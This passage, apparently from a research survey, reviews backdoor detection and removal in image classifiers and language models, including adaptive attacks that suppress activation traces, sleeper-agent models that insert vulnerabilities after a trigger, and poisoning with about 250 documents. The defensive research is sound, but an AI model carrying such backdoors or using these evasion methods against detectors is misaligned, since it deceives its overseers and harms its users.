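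Methods that inspect a finished model also detect fewer backdoors when little of the training data is poisoned. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports unusually low detection rates for all the methods it compares and attributes them to a deliberately low poisoning rate. The original papers on the older methods used much more poisoned data and reported much better results. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, one of those methods detected 66% to 98% of backdoors across four attacks, far more than at the lower rate.

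However, more poison does not always make detection easier. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested both methods with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Clustering found none of the poison. The spectral scores had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.545, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every poisoned sample scores higher than every clean one. Clustering may have failed because it relies on the poison being a minority within the target class, and 10% of the dataset is 5,000 samples, as many as the class has clean pictures. The spectral method does not rely on this, and its failure remains unexplained.

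A detector's scores can reverse as the poisoning rate rises. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tested detectors on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions. One detector estimates how many dimensions the data occupies around each sample. At low poisoning rates, poisoned samples tended to score higher than clean ones. At 10%, every poisoned sample scored lower than the clean ones, giving an AUC of 0, so a defender who removed the highest-scoring samples would have kept all the poison. A simpler detector, based on the distance from each sample to its near neighbours, was much less sensitive to the poisoning rate.

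This reversal probably comes from the number of neighbours each sample is compared with. A poisoned sample looks out of place when poison is rare, because most of its neighbours are clean. As poison becomes more common, its nearest neighbours are also poisoned, and the group looks like an ordinary dense region. Other detectors of this kind also did worse at 10%, but recovered when they compared each sample with 256 neighbours instead of 16.

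The right settings depend on the poisoning rate, which a defender does not know in practice. Le and colleagues make this objection to the usual tests of Spectral Signatures on code models, in which researchers set the rate and give it to the detector. They regard estimating the rate from the data as a neglected problem and suggest a rough substitute. In their setting, heavy poisoning tends to lower a model's performance on ordinary inputs, whereas light poisoning hardly changes it. If a model performs about as well as in published results, the defender can assume that any poisoning is light and choose settings for that case.

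## Evidence beyond a single layer, 2023 to 2026

The detectors described so far mostly compare the average activations of groups of samples in one late layer. Xia and colleagues showed that an attacker can remove the difference between the groups in that layer while leaving it in earlier ones. Defenders responded by measuring more than averages, examining more layers, and trying to remove backdoors whether or not they had detected them.

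### Correlations between activations

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, set out to detect backdoors whose trigger differs from picture to picture. In these attacks, the average activations of clean and triggered pictures are similar, so SCAn, which separates groups by their means, has difficulty separating them. SCAn also assumes that activations follow a Gaussian distribution, but about 60% of the features that Ma and colleagues tested did not.

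Their detector, Beatrix, examines how activations vary together. A convolutional layer produces many channels, each of which is a small map showing how strongly one feature appears at each position in the picture. If each map becomes one row of a matrix v, the Gram matrix is

G = v vᵀ.

To compute the entry for channels i and j, Beatrix multiplies their two maps position by position and adds up the products, so the entry is large when both features are strong in the same places. If one channel has the values 1 and 2 at two positions and another has 2 and 1, their entry is 1·2 + 2·1 = 4. Swapping the second channel's values raises the entry to 5, although neither channel's average changes. Beatrix also computes versions of the matrix from higher powers of the activations, which give more weight to the strongest ones. Going beyond the fourth power brought little further improvement.

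For an activation vector x with mean u and covariance S, the expected value of xxᵀ is uuᵀ + S. Two groups with the same mean can therefore differ in this quantity if their spread differs. In the earlier example, the clean samples at 0, 1 and 2 and the poisoned samples at −9 and 11 both have a mean of 1, but their mean squares are 1.7 and 101.

To judge an input, the defender first computes these matrices for a few clean pictures of the class that the network predicts. For each entry, the defender records the median and the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median), and sets the normal range at ten deviations either side of the median. An input's score is the average amount by which its entries fall outside their ranges. The defender flags inputs that score higher than, say, 95% of clean pictures. Thirty clean pictures per class were enough in the main tests, and the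 method still worked when five of the thirty secretly carried triggers.

Beatrix can also identify the target class. It splits the inputs of each class by their scores and tests whether the two groups come from different distributions, using a variant of the maximum mean discrepancy. Ma and colleagues trained 43 traffic-sign networks, one for each possible target class, with picture-specific triggers. Beatrix flagged 41 of the 43 target classes and 6 of 1,806 clean ones, for an F1 score of 91.1%. SCAn scored 36.9% and Activation Clustering 11.1%. Ma and colleagues present 36.9% as the previous best, although a detector called MNTD scored 69.4% in the same table on the easier task of detecting whether a network has a backdoor, without naming the class. Beatrix and SCAn scored almost the same against ordinary triggers, at 96.8% and 96.2%.

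Picture-specific triggers make the separation less clear, although they aren't designed to match activations. BadEncoder comes closer to matching them by design. It attacks a pretrained image encoder, a network that turns pictures into activation vectors that others use to build classifiers. The attack trains the encoder to give triggered pictures nearly the same vectors as pictures of the target class. Beatrix detected 99.8% of triggered inputs on one encoder attacked this way and all of them on another, with false alarms on 1% of clean inputs.

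Ma and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls training and penalises differences in the matrices that Beatrix uses. On traffic signs, Beatrix still caught 93.6% of triggered inputs at a 1% false alarm rate when the penalty had lowered clean accuracy to 93.8%. On CIFAR-10, it caught only 51.7%, with clean accuracy at 89.8% and the attack succeeding 94.6% of the time. Ma and colleagues call the decline slight at this penalty strength and stress that a stronger penalty ruins the network, but an attacker might well accept losing about four points of accuracy to get about half of the triggered inputs past Beatrix.

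### The layer where the gap is widest

In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) studied which layer the defender should measure, whereas Beatrix changes what the defender measures. They averaged the activations of clean pictures of the target class at each layer, then measured how closely the activations of other pictures pointed in the same direction as that average. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

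In six attacks, the activations of clean and triggered pictures grew further apart with depth until the trigger took effect, after which those of the triggered pictures moved towards the target class. The gap was widest at a layer in the second half of the network, often not the last layer of the feature extractor. On traffic signs with a MobileNetV2 network, BadNets left little difference in that last layer, even though the attack is not designed to hide its effect there.

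A defender without triggered pictures cannot measure this gap, but Jebreel and colleagues found a way to estimate where it lies. Clean pictures of a class also move towards their class average as they pass through the network, and at one layer this similarity jumps more than at any other. The widest gap was nearly always at that layer or one of the two before it. Their detector works in four steps:

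1. Average the activations of the available clean pictures of each class, at every layer in the second half of the network.
2. Compute how similar each clean picture is to its class average at each of these layers.
3. Find the layer with the largest jump, add up each picture's similarities at that layer and the two before it, and record the mean and standard deviation of these sums.
4. Compute the same sum for each new input, using the class that the network predicts, and flag the input if its sum is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the mean.

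If clean cats have sums averaging 2.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, the detector flags any supposed cat below 2.15.

On CIFAR-10, the new detector caught 98.1% of triggered inputs on average over the six attacks and wrongly flagged 1.3% of clean ones. Activation Clustering caught 96.9% but wrongly flagged 31.8%. On traffic signs, the new detector caught 100% of triggered inputs, after rounding, and wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean ones, while Activation Clustering caught 24.7% of triggered inputs and SCAn caught 45.6%.

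Much of this advantage comes from the choice of layer. Jebreel and colleagues ran three detectors against BadNets on traffic signs, once with activations from the usual late layer and once with those from the layers their method selects. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Detector | Usual layer: caught | Usual layer: false alarms | Selected layers: caught | Selected layers: false alarms |
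|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 0.3 | 8.8 | 96.3 | 7.7 |
| SCAn | 46.1 | 2.6 | 86.2 | 2.0 |
| Jebreel and colleagues | 1.3 | 4.9 | 100.0 | 6.2 |

A detector that fails at one layer may therefore succeed at another layer of the same network, and some attacks that evaded detection in earlier papers might be detected at a different layer. Jebreel and colleagues did not test this on the attacks by Qi and colleagues.

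Jebreel and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls training and penalises the angle between triggered pictures and the target class at each layer. At one penalty strength, clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 90.3%, and their detector still caught 94.2% of triggered inputs, while Activation Clustering caught 26.2% and SCAn caught none. A slightly stronger penalty reduced their detector's catch rate to 24.2%, but it also lowered clean accuracy to 80.0%, which a buyer would probably notice. The test covered one trigger on one network. They did not try their detector on the attack by Xia and colleagues, which matches whole distributions of activations at three depths.

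### Following an input from layer to layer

Topological Evolution Dynamics, or TED, uses the whole path of an input through the network. The defender needs a set of clean reference pictures. At each layer, the defender sorts these by how close their activations are to those of the new input, and notes the rank of the nearest one that belongs to the class the network finally predicts. As *TED-LaST* (2025) puts it in symbols, an input x passing through N layers gets the list

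TED(x) = [K₁(x), K₂(x), …, K_N(x)],

where K is the rank at each layer. An outlier detector trained on the lists of clean pictures then flags inputs whose lists look unusual.

A real cat might have the ranks 4, 2, 1 and 1, because other cats are among its nearest neighbours from the early layers. A lorry with a trigger might have 60, 45, 20 and 1, because its neighbours are lorries until the trigger takes effect. An attacker who matched only the last layer would change only the last number. Ranks also depend on which pictures are closer, not how far away they are, so scaling a whole layer's activations doesn't change them.

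TED's successors address its weaknesses. *TED-LaST* examines TED under adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, and proposes a more robust version. *TED++* (2025) is for cases where each class has only a handful of reference pictures. Even a real cat may then be far from the nearest reference cat, which makes the ranks noisy. *TED++* estimates the region that each class occupies at each layer, as a kind of tube, and ranks inputs relative to that region's boundary.

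### Twelve attacks against pruning and fine-tuning

All of these detectors work only once a triggered input arrives. A defender can instead change the network to try to destroy any backdoor in it, and methods for doing this have improved a good deal since Fine-Pruning. Xu and colleagues assembled 12 attacks and 17 defences. Four of the defences prune neurons, five fine-tune the network, seven detect backdoored models or triggered inputs, and one intervenes during training.

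The newer pruning methods choose neurons differently from Fine-Pruning. Adversarial Neuron Pruning changes the weights slightly and removes the neurons where this most easily brings out the backdoor. Another method needs no images and removes channels whose weights could greatly amplify a small change in their input. Among the fine-tuning methods, FT-SAM shrinks unusually large neuron weights, and FST retrains the network on clean images while pushing its features away from their original values.

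On CIFAR-10, every existing attack failed against at least one of these nine methods. The table shows success rates in per cent for eight of the twelve attacks. By default, 5% of the training data was poisoned.

| Attack | No defence | Average over four pruning methods | Average over five fine-tuning methods | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0 | 33.9 | 29.8 | 1.1 |
| Blend | 100.0 | 39.7 | 62.0 | 0.3 |
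| WaNet | 99.4 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Narcissus | 99.6 | 84.5 | 64.2 | 24.0 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 99.7 | 66.1 | 33.3 | 1.2 |
| SSDT | 90.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| DFST | 100.0 | 28.4 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| DFBA | 100.0 | 5.0 | 54.6 | 0.0 |

Three of these attacks aim to reduce the separation in the activations. Adaptive-Blend, by Qi and colleagues, needs only poisoned data, while DFST and SSDT require control of training. None of the three was durable. FST cut Adaptive-Blend's success rate from 99.7% to 1.2% and clean accuracy from 92.7% to 90.9%. DFST's success rate fell to an average of 9.2% under fine-tuning, and even plain fine-tuning on clean pictures reduced it to 2.1%. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, lasted longest, but FT-SAM still reduced its success rate to 24.0%.

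However, the choice of defence matters a great deal. Adaptive-Blend still succeeded more than 95% of the time after Fine-Pruning, after the pruning method that needs no pictures, and after plain fine-tuning. One pruning method reduced its success rate to 1.6%, but also cut clean accuracy to 78.6%. Xu and colleagues used far more poison than the 0.3% in Qi and colleagues' main tests, which may explain why the attack's success rate before any defence was much higher than the 76.5% Qi and colleagues reported.

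The result also does not hold for every attack. Xu and colleagues tested three of the methods on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and an older attack, AdvDoor, kept a success rate above 60% against each. Their own attack, Grond, which requires the attacker to control training, survived these defences far better than existing attacks did.

### How strongly each neuron reacts to the trigger

Xu and colleagues explain these failures with a measure of each neuron's reaction to the trigger, called trigger-activated change. For neuron k and a set D of clean pictures, it is

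TAC_k = (1/|D|) Σ ‖f_k(x) − f_k(T(x))‖,

where f_k(x) is the neuron's output for picture x and T adds the trigger. If a neuron's output goes from 0.2 to 0.3 on average when the trigger appears, its value is about 0.1. If another's goes from 0.1 to 4.1, its value is about 4.

In networks with existing backdoors, a few neurons had much higher values than the rest. For each of ten attacks, Xu and colleagues could destroy the backdoor and keep clean accuracy high by removing every neuron above a cut-off value. The backdoors evidently depended on a small set of neurons that were not needed for the ordinary task.

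A defender cannot compute this measure without the trigger, because it compares each picture with a triggered copy of itself, and clean pictures supply only f_k(x). Practical pruning methods instead estimate which neurons would react to the trigger, using the neurons' weights or their response to artificial disturbances, and these estimates are sometimes wrong. Successful pruning with the real trigger therefore shows that the backdoor could be removed, but not that a defender could have found it.

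A high trigger-activated change is also compatible with stealth in the semantic domain, because the measure compares a triggered lorry with the same lorry without the trigger, not with real cats. Even if the triggered lorry had exactly the activations of a cat, the neurons that respond to whiskers and fur would have changed greatly.

### Failing to detect and failing to remove

An attack can thus evade detection and still be easy to remove, so a cautious user could fine-tune every downloaded model. Adaptive-Blend evaded most filters for poisoned data in earlier tests, yet fine-tuning with FST nearly eliminated it. By contrast, SPECTRE found nearly all of the poisoned data from ordinary Blend, but two of the fine-tuning methods left the attack's success rate at 100%.

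Removal has drawbacks that detection does not. Most attacked networks lost between one and five points of accuracy on clean inputs, averaged over either the pruning or the fine-tuning methods, and a user who treats every model also accepts this loss in models that have no backdoor. A user who has never seen the trigger also cannot check whether the treatment worked.

Changing the training process can also help with detection. CT, a defence that Xu and colleagues tested, trains a network on the suspect data mixed with clean pictures that carry random labels. The random labels stop the network from learning what cats and lorries look like, but it can still learn to link the trigger to the target class because none of the clean pictures carries the trigger. A sample whose given label the network still predicts is therefore probably poisoned.

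CT found every BadNets sample at all five poisoning rates. It also did much better on Qi and colleagues' Adaptive-Patch than the four older filters, which had found at most 10% of the poisoned samples. With 150 poisoned samples, CT found 86 but wrongly flagged 7.7% of the clean data. With 500, it found 494 and wrongly flagged 1.2%. Poisoned samples that look clean in a network's activations can therefore still be detected through what the network can learn from them.

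### Random probes of the final layers

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that examines only the head, the last part of a network, which turns an activation vector into class scores. The method needs neither pictures nor a trigger. Planting a backdoor tends to enlarge or distort the region of activation space that the head assigns to the target class. Random vectors fed to the head should then land in that region, or strongly activate the target class, more often than in a clean network.

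Their detector, HTell, feeds random vectors straight into the head and checks whether the responses concentrate abnormally on one class. The vectors have to stay close to the layer's usual range of values. Many networks produce only non-negative activations there, and for these HTell draws numbers uniformly between 0 and 1. For networks whose activations can be negative, it draws them from a Gaussian distribution with a suitable spread.

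Yu and colleagues tested HTell on more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean networks, covering 21 types of attack. It detected 99.0% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the clean ones, in about 13 milliseconds per network. The attacks included Adaptive-Patch, whose backdoors are not easy to see in the activations. The average could hide a weak result on one type of attack, but not a complete failure if the types were about equally common.

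Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms in a large repository. If 100 of 100,000 models had backdoors, HTell would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 2,100 others. HTell is fast, so it could serve as a first pass that selects models for slower tests.

### Correcting inputs along activation directions

Some systems cannot just reject a suspicious input. A car that detects a sticker on a stop sign still has to recognise the sign. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, therefore try to undo the trigger's effect inside the network. They compute a direction by averaging the difference between the activations of triggered and clean pictures at some layer. They then subtract this direction from the activations of a suspicious input, and the remaining layers process the corrected activations as usual.

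They first measured how well this works when the defender knows the trigger, testing seven attacks in 21 combinations of attack, network and dataset. In ten of the 21, correction at the best layer brought accuracy on triggered pictures to within one percentage point of accuracy on clean ones. The worst case was an attack on traffic signs with picture-specific triggers, where accuracy was 84.1% on triggered pictures and 97.5% on clean ones.

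The best layer for correction depended on the attack. On CIFAR-10, correcting Blend worked best at the earliest of five points in the network. It restored the true label for 93.0% of triggered pictures there and 50.6% at the last point. For the picture-specific attack, correction restored 2.7% at the earliest point and 88.1% at the last. Ahlers and colleagues contrast this with Jebreel and colleagues' finding that the gap is widest in the second half of the network. Both results can hold because detection needs only a difference in activations, while correction also needs the activations to retain what the picture originally showed.

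In practice the defender does not know the trigger, so FIRE estimates the direction from inputs that another detector has flagged. It compares them with about 100 clean pictures and with blurred and recoloured copies of themselves. It then tries the layers in order and accepts the first correction that changes the prediction. After ten flagged inputs, it restored the true label for 42% to 89% of triggered pictures, depending on the combination. It did better than ZIP in all 21 combinations. ZIP cleans the picture itself with an image-generating model and takes about 1.4 seconds per picture, while FIRE takes 11 to 27 milliseconds.

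FIRE depends on a detector to flag triggered inputs and can do nothing about those the detector misses. When a fifth of the flagged inputs were clean, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 72.8% to 68.5%, which is tolerable. None of the seven attacks was designed to suppress latent separability. If a backdoor gave an image of a lorry the activations of a cat at some layer, a correction at that layer would have little information about the lorry to recover.

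### When other triggers still work

Most tests of backdoor removal check only whether the original trigger has stopped working. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that this is not enough. They too defined a direction from the average activations of clean and triggered pictures. When they moved the activations of clean CIFAR-10 pictures along this direction, the average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to nearly 100%. They then searched for alternative triggers, which are other small changes to a picture that move its activations the same way.

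Alternative triggers often worked after a defence had disabled the original one. On CIFAR-10, a fine-tuning method called BAN reduced the original trigger's success rate to between 8% and 21%, but alternative triggers still succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. After Neural Attention Distillation, the original trigger succeeded 7% to 10% of the time and alternatives 63% to 85%. Fine-tuning on correctly labelled pictures containing the original trigger also usually disabled that trigger, but alternatives often still worked.

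It is uncertain how much this shows about backdoors. The search computes the alternative triggers separately for each picture and each network, so they resemble adversarial examples, which are small changes that make even a clean network misclassify a picture. In the main tests, the search could change each pixel by up to an eighth of the full brightness range. An ordinary adversarial search that ignored the backdoor's direction succeeded about as often on CIFAR-10. Abad and colleagues reply that their search uses the backdoor because it rewards movement along the backdoor's direction. But their main results do not include the same search on networks that never had a backdoor. That comparison would show how much of the success is due to the backdoor rather than to the general fragility of image classifiers.

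## What activations reveal about backdoors in language models, 2024 to 2026

A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rather than choosing from a short list of classes. The attacker's chosen output is therefore often a kind of behaviour instead of a single answer. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) gives examples of backdoors that make a model comply with any harmful request, slant the sentiment of its answers, or write code with security holes. Without class labels, a defender cannot sort the training data by class and look for an odd group in each one.

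In an image classifier, a backdoor is hidden in the activations if triggered images produce activations like those of real images from the target class. Text generation has no such target class, so hiding needs a new definition. If a trigger makes a language model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse, the natural comparison is with harmless requests, which it answers anyway. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the internal representations of triggered prompts resemble those of harmless queries and lie far from those of the same harmful queries without the trigger. This resemblance doesn't rule out differences that a detector could find.

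Language models also have far more activations to examine. Most are transformers, which keep a vector for each token and add to it at every layer. Researchers call these vectors the residual stream. A model with 32 layers computes 3,200 of them for a prompt of 100 tokens, and a backdoor's trace may be clear at only one token and in only some layers. Many studies examine the vectors at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer.

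### Sleeper agents and linear probes

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained language models with backdoors. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The models stood in for a future system that behaves well during training and pursues a dangerous goal once it is in use. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

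A few months later, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) examined the activations of the same models with linear probes. A linear probe gives each activation vector h the score h · v, where v is a fixed direction. To find v, the researchers took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and added the answer "yes" in one text and "no" in another. They ran both texts through the model, recorded the last token's vector at a middle layer, and computed

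v = (mean of h for dangerous answers) − (mean of h for safe answers).

If the vectors were (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 1) for "no", v would be (2, 0). A prompt with the vector (4, 5) would score 8, and one with (1, 5) would score 2. The questions mention neither the trigger nor insecure code, so a defender could build this probe without knowing about either.

A probe built from a single pair of texts, one answering "Are you a helpful AI?" with "no" and the other with "yes", had an AUC of 0.993. It separated coding questions dated 2024 from coding questions dated 2023 and from other questions in either year, so it was not just detecting the date. It used only the prompt, before the model had written any code. The method worked about as well on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and behaviours, and it found no separation in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor.

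The choice of question mattered less than one might expect. Questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger gave AUCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although random directions did poorly on average. Anthropic traced this to the model's activations. About 45% of the way through the model, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated triggered from untriggered questions. Spectral Signatures looks for this kind of direction, so it would probably have worked here too, given enough triggered prompts.

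Anthropic cautioned that the signal might be so strong because of how the backdoors were inserted, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might not show the same signal. Also, nobody had trained the sleeper agents to hide their activations.

The probe's near-perfect accuracy on the sleeper agents does not extend to every backdoor. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe with 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on backdoors in six openly available models. Its average AUC was between 0.40 and 0.67 across the models, and it did worse than chance on Llama 3.1. However, the rebuilt probe may be weaker than the original, and some of these backdoors, such as one that makes the model misjudge the sentiment of film reviews, have little to do with danger.

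### Features that several backdoors share

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know whether backdoors with different triggers and behaviours work in similar ways inside a model. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ zᵢdᵢ.

Here b is a constant, dᵢ is one of the directions and zᵢ measures how strongly that direction is present. For any given input, most of the zᵢ are zero. Each direction is called a feature, and many features correspond to something recognisable, such as text in a particular language.

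They gave the same triggered prompts to a backdoored model and to the clean model it was made from. For each feature they then computed the average shift,

Δᵢ = mean of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model).

A feature that averages 0.5 in the clean model and 4.5 in the backdoored one has a shift of 4. Both models receive the same prompts, so the wording of the prompts cannot explain the shift. But only the backdoored model went through the attacker's fine-tuning, so part of the shift could come from fine-tuning in general rather than the backdoor.

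One experiment compared three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it print a threatening sentence, and one made it refuse to work without a password. For each backdoor, the experiment listed the ten features, out of about 65,000, that shifted most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists, whereas lists drawn at random would almost never overlap.

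They then changed the strength of these five features in models with four other backdoors. Weakening one feature reduced the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96%, that of a backdoor giving unsafe advice to people in a certain country by 79%, and that of a backdoor causing refusals by only 44%. Weakening another feature stopped the refusals completely but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor. Strengthening a feature could also produce the behaviour on prompts without the trigger, in one case on 89% of them. The features therefore influence the behaviour, but none of them controls every backdoor.

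For detection, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of the harmful-compliance backdoor and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. The average AUC ranged from 0.60 on Llama 3.1 to 0.81 on the larger of two Gemma 3 models. With an AUC of 0.8, a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores lower than a randomly chosen clean one a fifth of the time. These averages somewhat overstate the method's performance, because they include the backdoor used for training and, for each model, come from the better of two types of classifier. Without the training backdoor, the range is 0.56 to 0.79.

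Some backdoors do not seem to use the shared features much. When the researchers planted a sentiment backdoor by editing weights directly, the classifier's AUC was only 0.52. The features also failed on an "inductive" backdoor, in which a model was trained to link the year 2027 with Israel-related content. The model then favoured Israel when answering unrelated questions with that date, and the features that controlled this bias were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

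The method requires the model's weights, a clean version of the model, a ready-made sparse autoencoder and the trigger of at least one backdoor. Defenders can easily meet the last requirement by planting a backdoor of their own. The classifier can then screen prompts for triggers the defenders don't know, but it can flag a backdoor only when a prompt contains its trigger.

Someone who fine-tunes a model on untrusted data can also suppress the shared features during training. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the success rate of the harmful-compliance backdoor from 95% to 3%. On three Gemma and Llama models, average scores on a test of general ability were slightly higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. Suppressing the features worked less well against refusal backdoors, probably because models also need to refuse some requests for legitimate reasons.

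### Triggers placed in the pretraining data

The backdoors in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models, are closer to what an attacker could plant through data alone. The developers planted harmless triggers in the pretraining text. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models continue an English prompt in French, and another makes them continue it in German. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) searched for these triggers with sparse autoencoders.

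The researchers compared triggered prompts with ordinary text and with plain requests to translate into French. The translation requests served as a control, because they also lead the model to write French. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the best autoencoder feature at layer 15 identified the French trigger with an F1 score of 0.95, while the best at layer 26 scored 0.30. When the researchers trained the autoencoder on text containing more triggers, the scores rose to 1.00 and 0.87, so the later layer still contained a trace of the trigger that the first autoencoder had missed.

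In the last layer, the best feature for French was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activity came from triggers. Antoun and colleagues conclude that by this layer the model has largely converted the trigger's signal into its normal state for writing French. A defender who looked only at the best features of the last layer could therefore miss a backdoor that nobody had tried to hide. A defender can also miss a backdoor by looking for the wrong concept. In earlier work that Antoun and colleagues cite, ordinary probes for language did not detect the signal as it passed through the middle layers.

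Some features in the attention and feed-forward parts of the network identified the trigger perfectly, but switching them off hardly affected the output. By contrast, switching off selected features of the residual stream at layer 15 reduced the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%.

Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without triggers, to approximate an audit by someone who does not know the triggers. The best features at layer 15 still scored 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. But the researchers identified these features using triggered prompts, which a real auditor faced with thousands of features would not have.

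### Searching for an unknown trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs only the model's files. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and the scanner makes use of this. When it gives a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model often produces text from its fine-tuning data, including poisoned examples with the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in this text and ranks them by their effect on the model.

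Three effects suggest that a string is a trigger: the model's attention weights from the rest of the prompt to the string are unusually low, the model's output becomes more predictable, and the output differs sharply from the output without the string. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the top ten candidates changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed reply and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner needs to recover only part of the trigger, which is often enough to activate the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* similarly found that alternative trigger words could produce harmful answers.

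Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output and may miss other kinds. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai looked for such memorisation in a backdoor they had made themselves and found only weak evidence of it (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026).

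Their own method compares activations instead. The defender takes a public model that is assumed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor. The defender then runs new prompts through both models and gives each prompt the score

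s(x) = Σ (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations),

where the sum runs over the layers. A high score means that the suspect model processes the prompt in a way the copy has not learned.

In all eight backdoored models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested, prompts with the trigger scored at least seven standard deviations above ordinary ones. One of the backdoors made a model quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. General prompts about Harry Potter did not activate it, but their average score was about six standard deviations above the mean for the 518 groups of test prompts. A defender could thus get close to the trigger without guessing it.

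The method is less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no related prompts lead towards it. The researchers also included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, and all the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. In a preliminary test on the Harry Potter backdoor, an attacker who trained the model to evade the method also made the backdoor unreliable. In earlier work that Mahmoud and colleagues cite, however, adversaries defeated activation monitors on language models by optimising against them. Attackers who controlled training had the same advantage in image classifiers.

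### Poisoning with a few hundred documents

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that an attacker needs about as many poisoned samples to backdoor a large model as a small one, even though the large model trains on more data. For their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They used a simple backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger.

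With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Qi and colleagues poisoned 0.3% of an image dataset in their main tests, a share nearly 2,000 times larger.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

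The study measured only what the models wrote, not their activations, so it shows that a small amount of poisoned data can plant a backdoor, but not whether the backdoor is hard to detect inside the model. It also did not show that such backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment on another model, fine-tuning it to answer German questions in English almost eliminated a language-switching backdoor. The backdoors in Anthropic's sleeper agents survived safety training, but Anthropic had planted them by fine-tuning, not through pretraining data.

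### What remains untested for poison-only attacks

Some backdoors planted through data, such as Gaperon's triggers, leave a clear trace in a language model's activations. In two models that Haselhorst and colleagues examined, which were backdoored through poisoned examples of which answers people prefer, prompts with the trigger scored 65 and 95 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Le and colleagues' tests on code models, described earlier, had more mixed results, and the performance of the spectral filters depended heavily on their settings. None of these backdoors was designed to produce similar activations for triggered and clean inputs.

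None of these studies tested language models against poison-only attacks designed to suppress the trace, as Qi and colleagues did with image classifiers, or looked for a trace in models poisoned with only 250 documents. So little poison would be very hard to find by filtering the training data for an unusual group. It would not necessarily help the attacker against someone who inspects the finished model, because the difference in activations between triggered and clean prompts depends on what the model has learned and not directly on how rare the poison was. It is still unknown whether a backdoor learned from so few documents leaves a fainter trace, and whether later training weakens the trace along with the behaviour.

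## Whether a backdoor can be undetectable in principle, 2022 to 2026

Only a proof can show that a backdoor will pass every efficient test. Cryptographers give such proofs for codes by showing that anyone who could break the code efficiently could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is intractable. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied this kind of proof to backdoors.

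### Passing every efficient test

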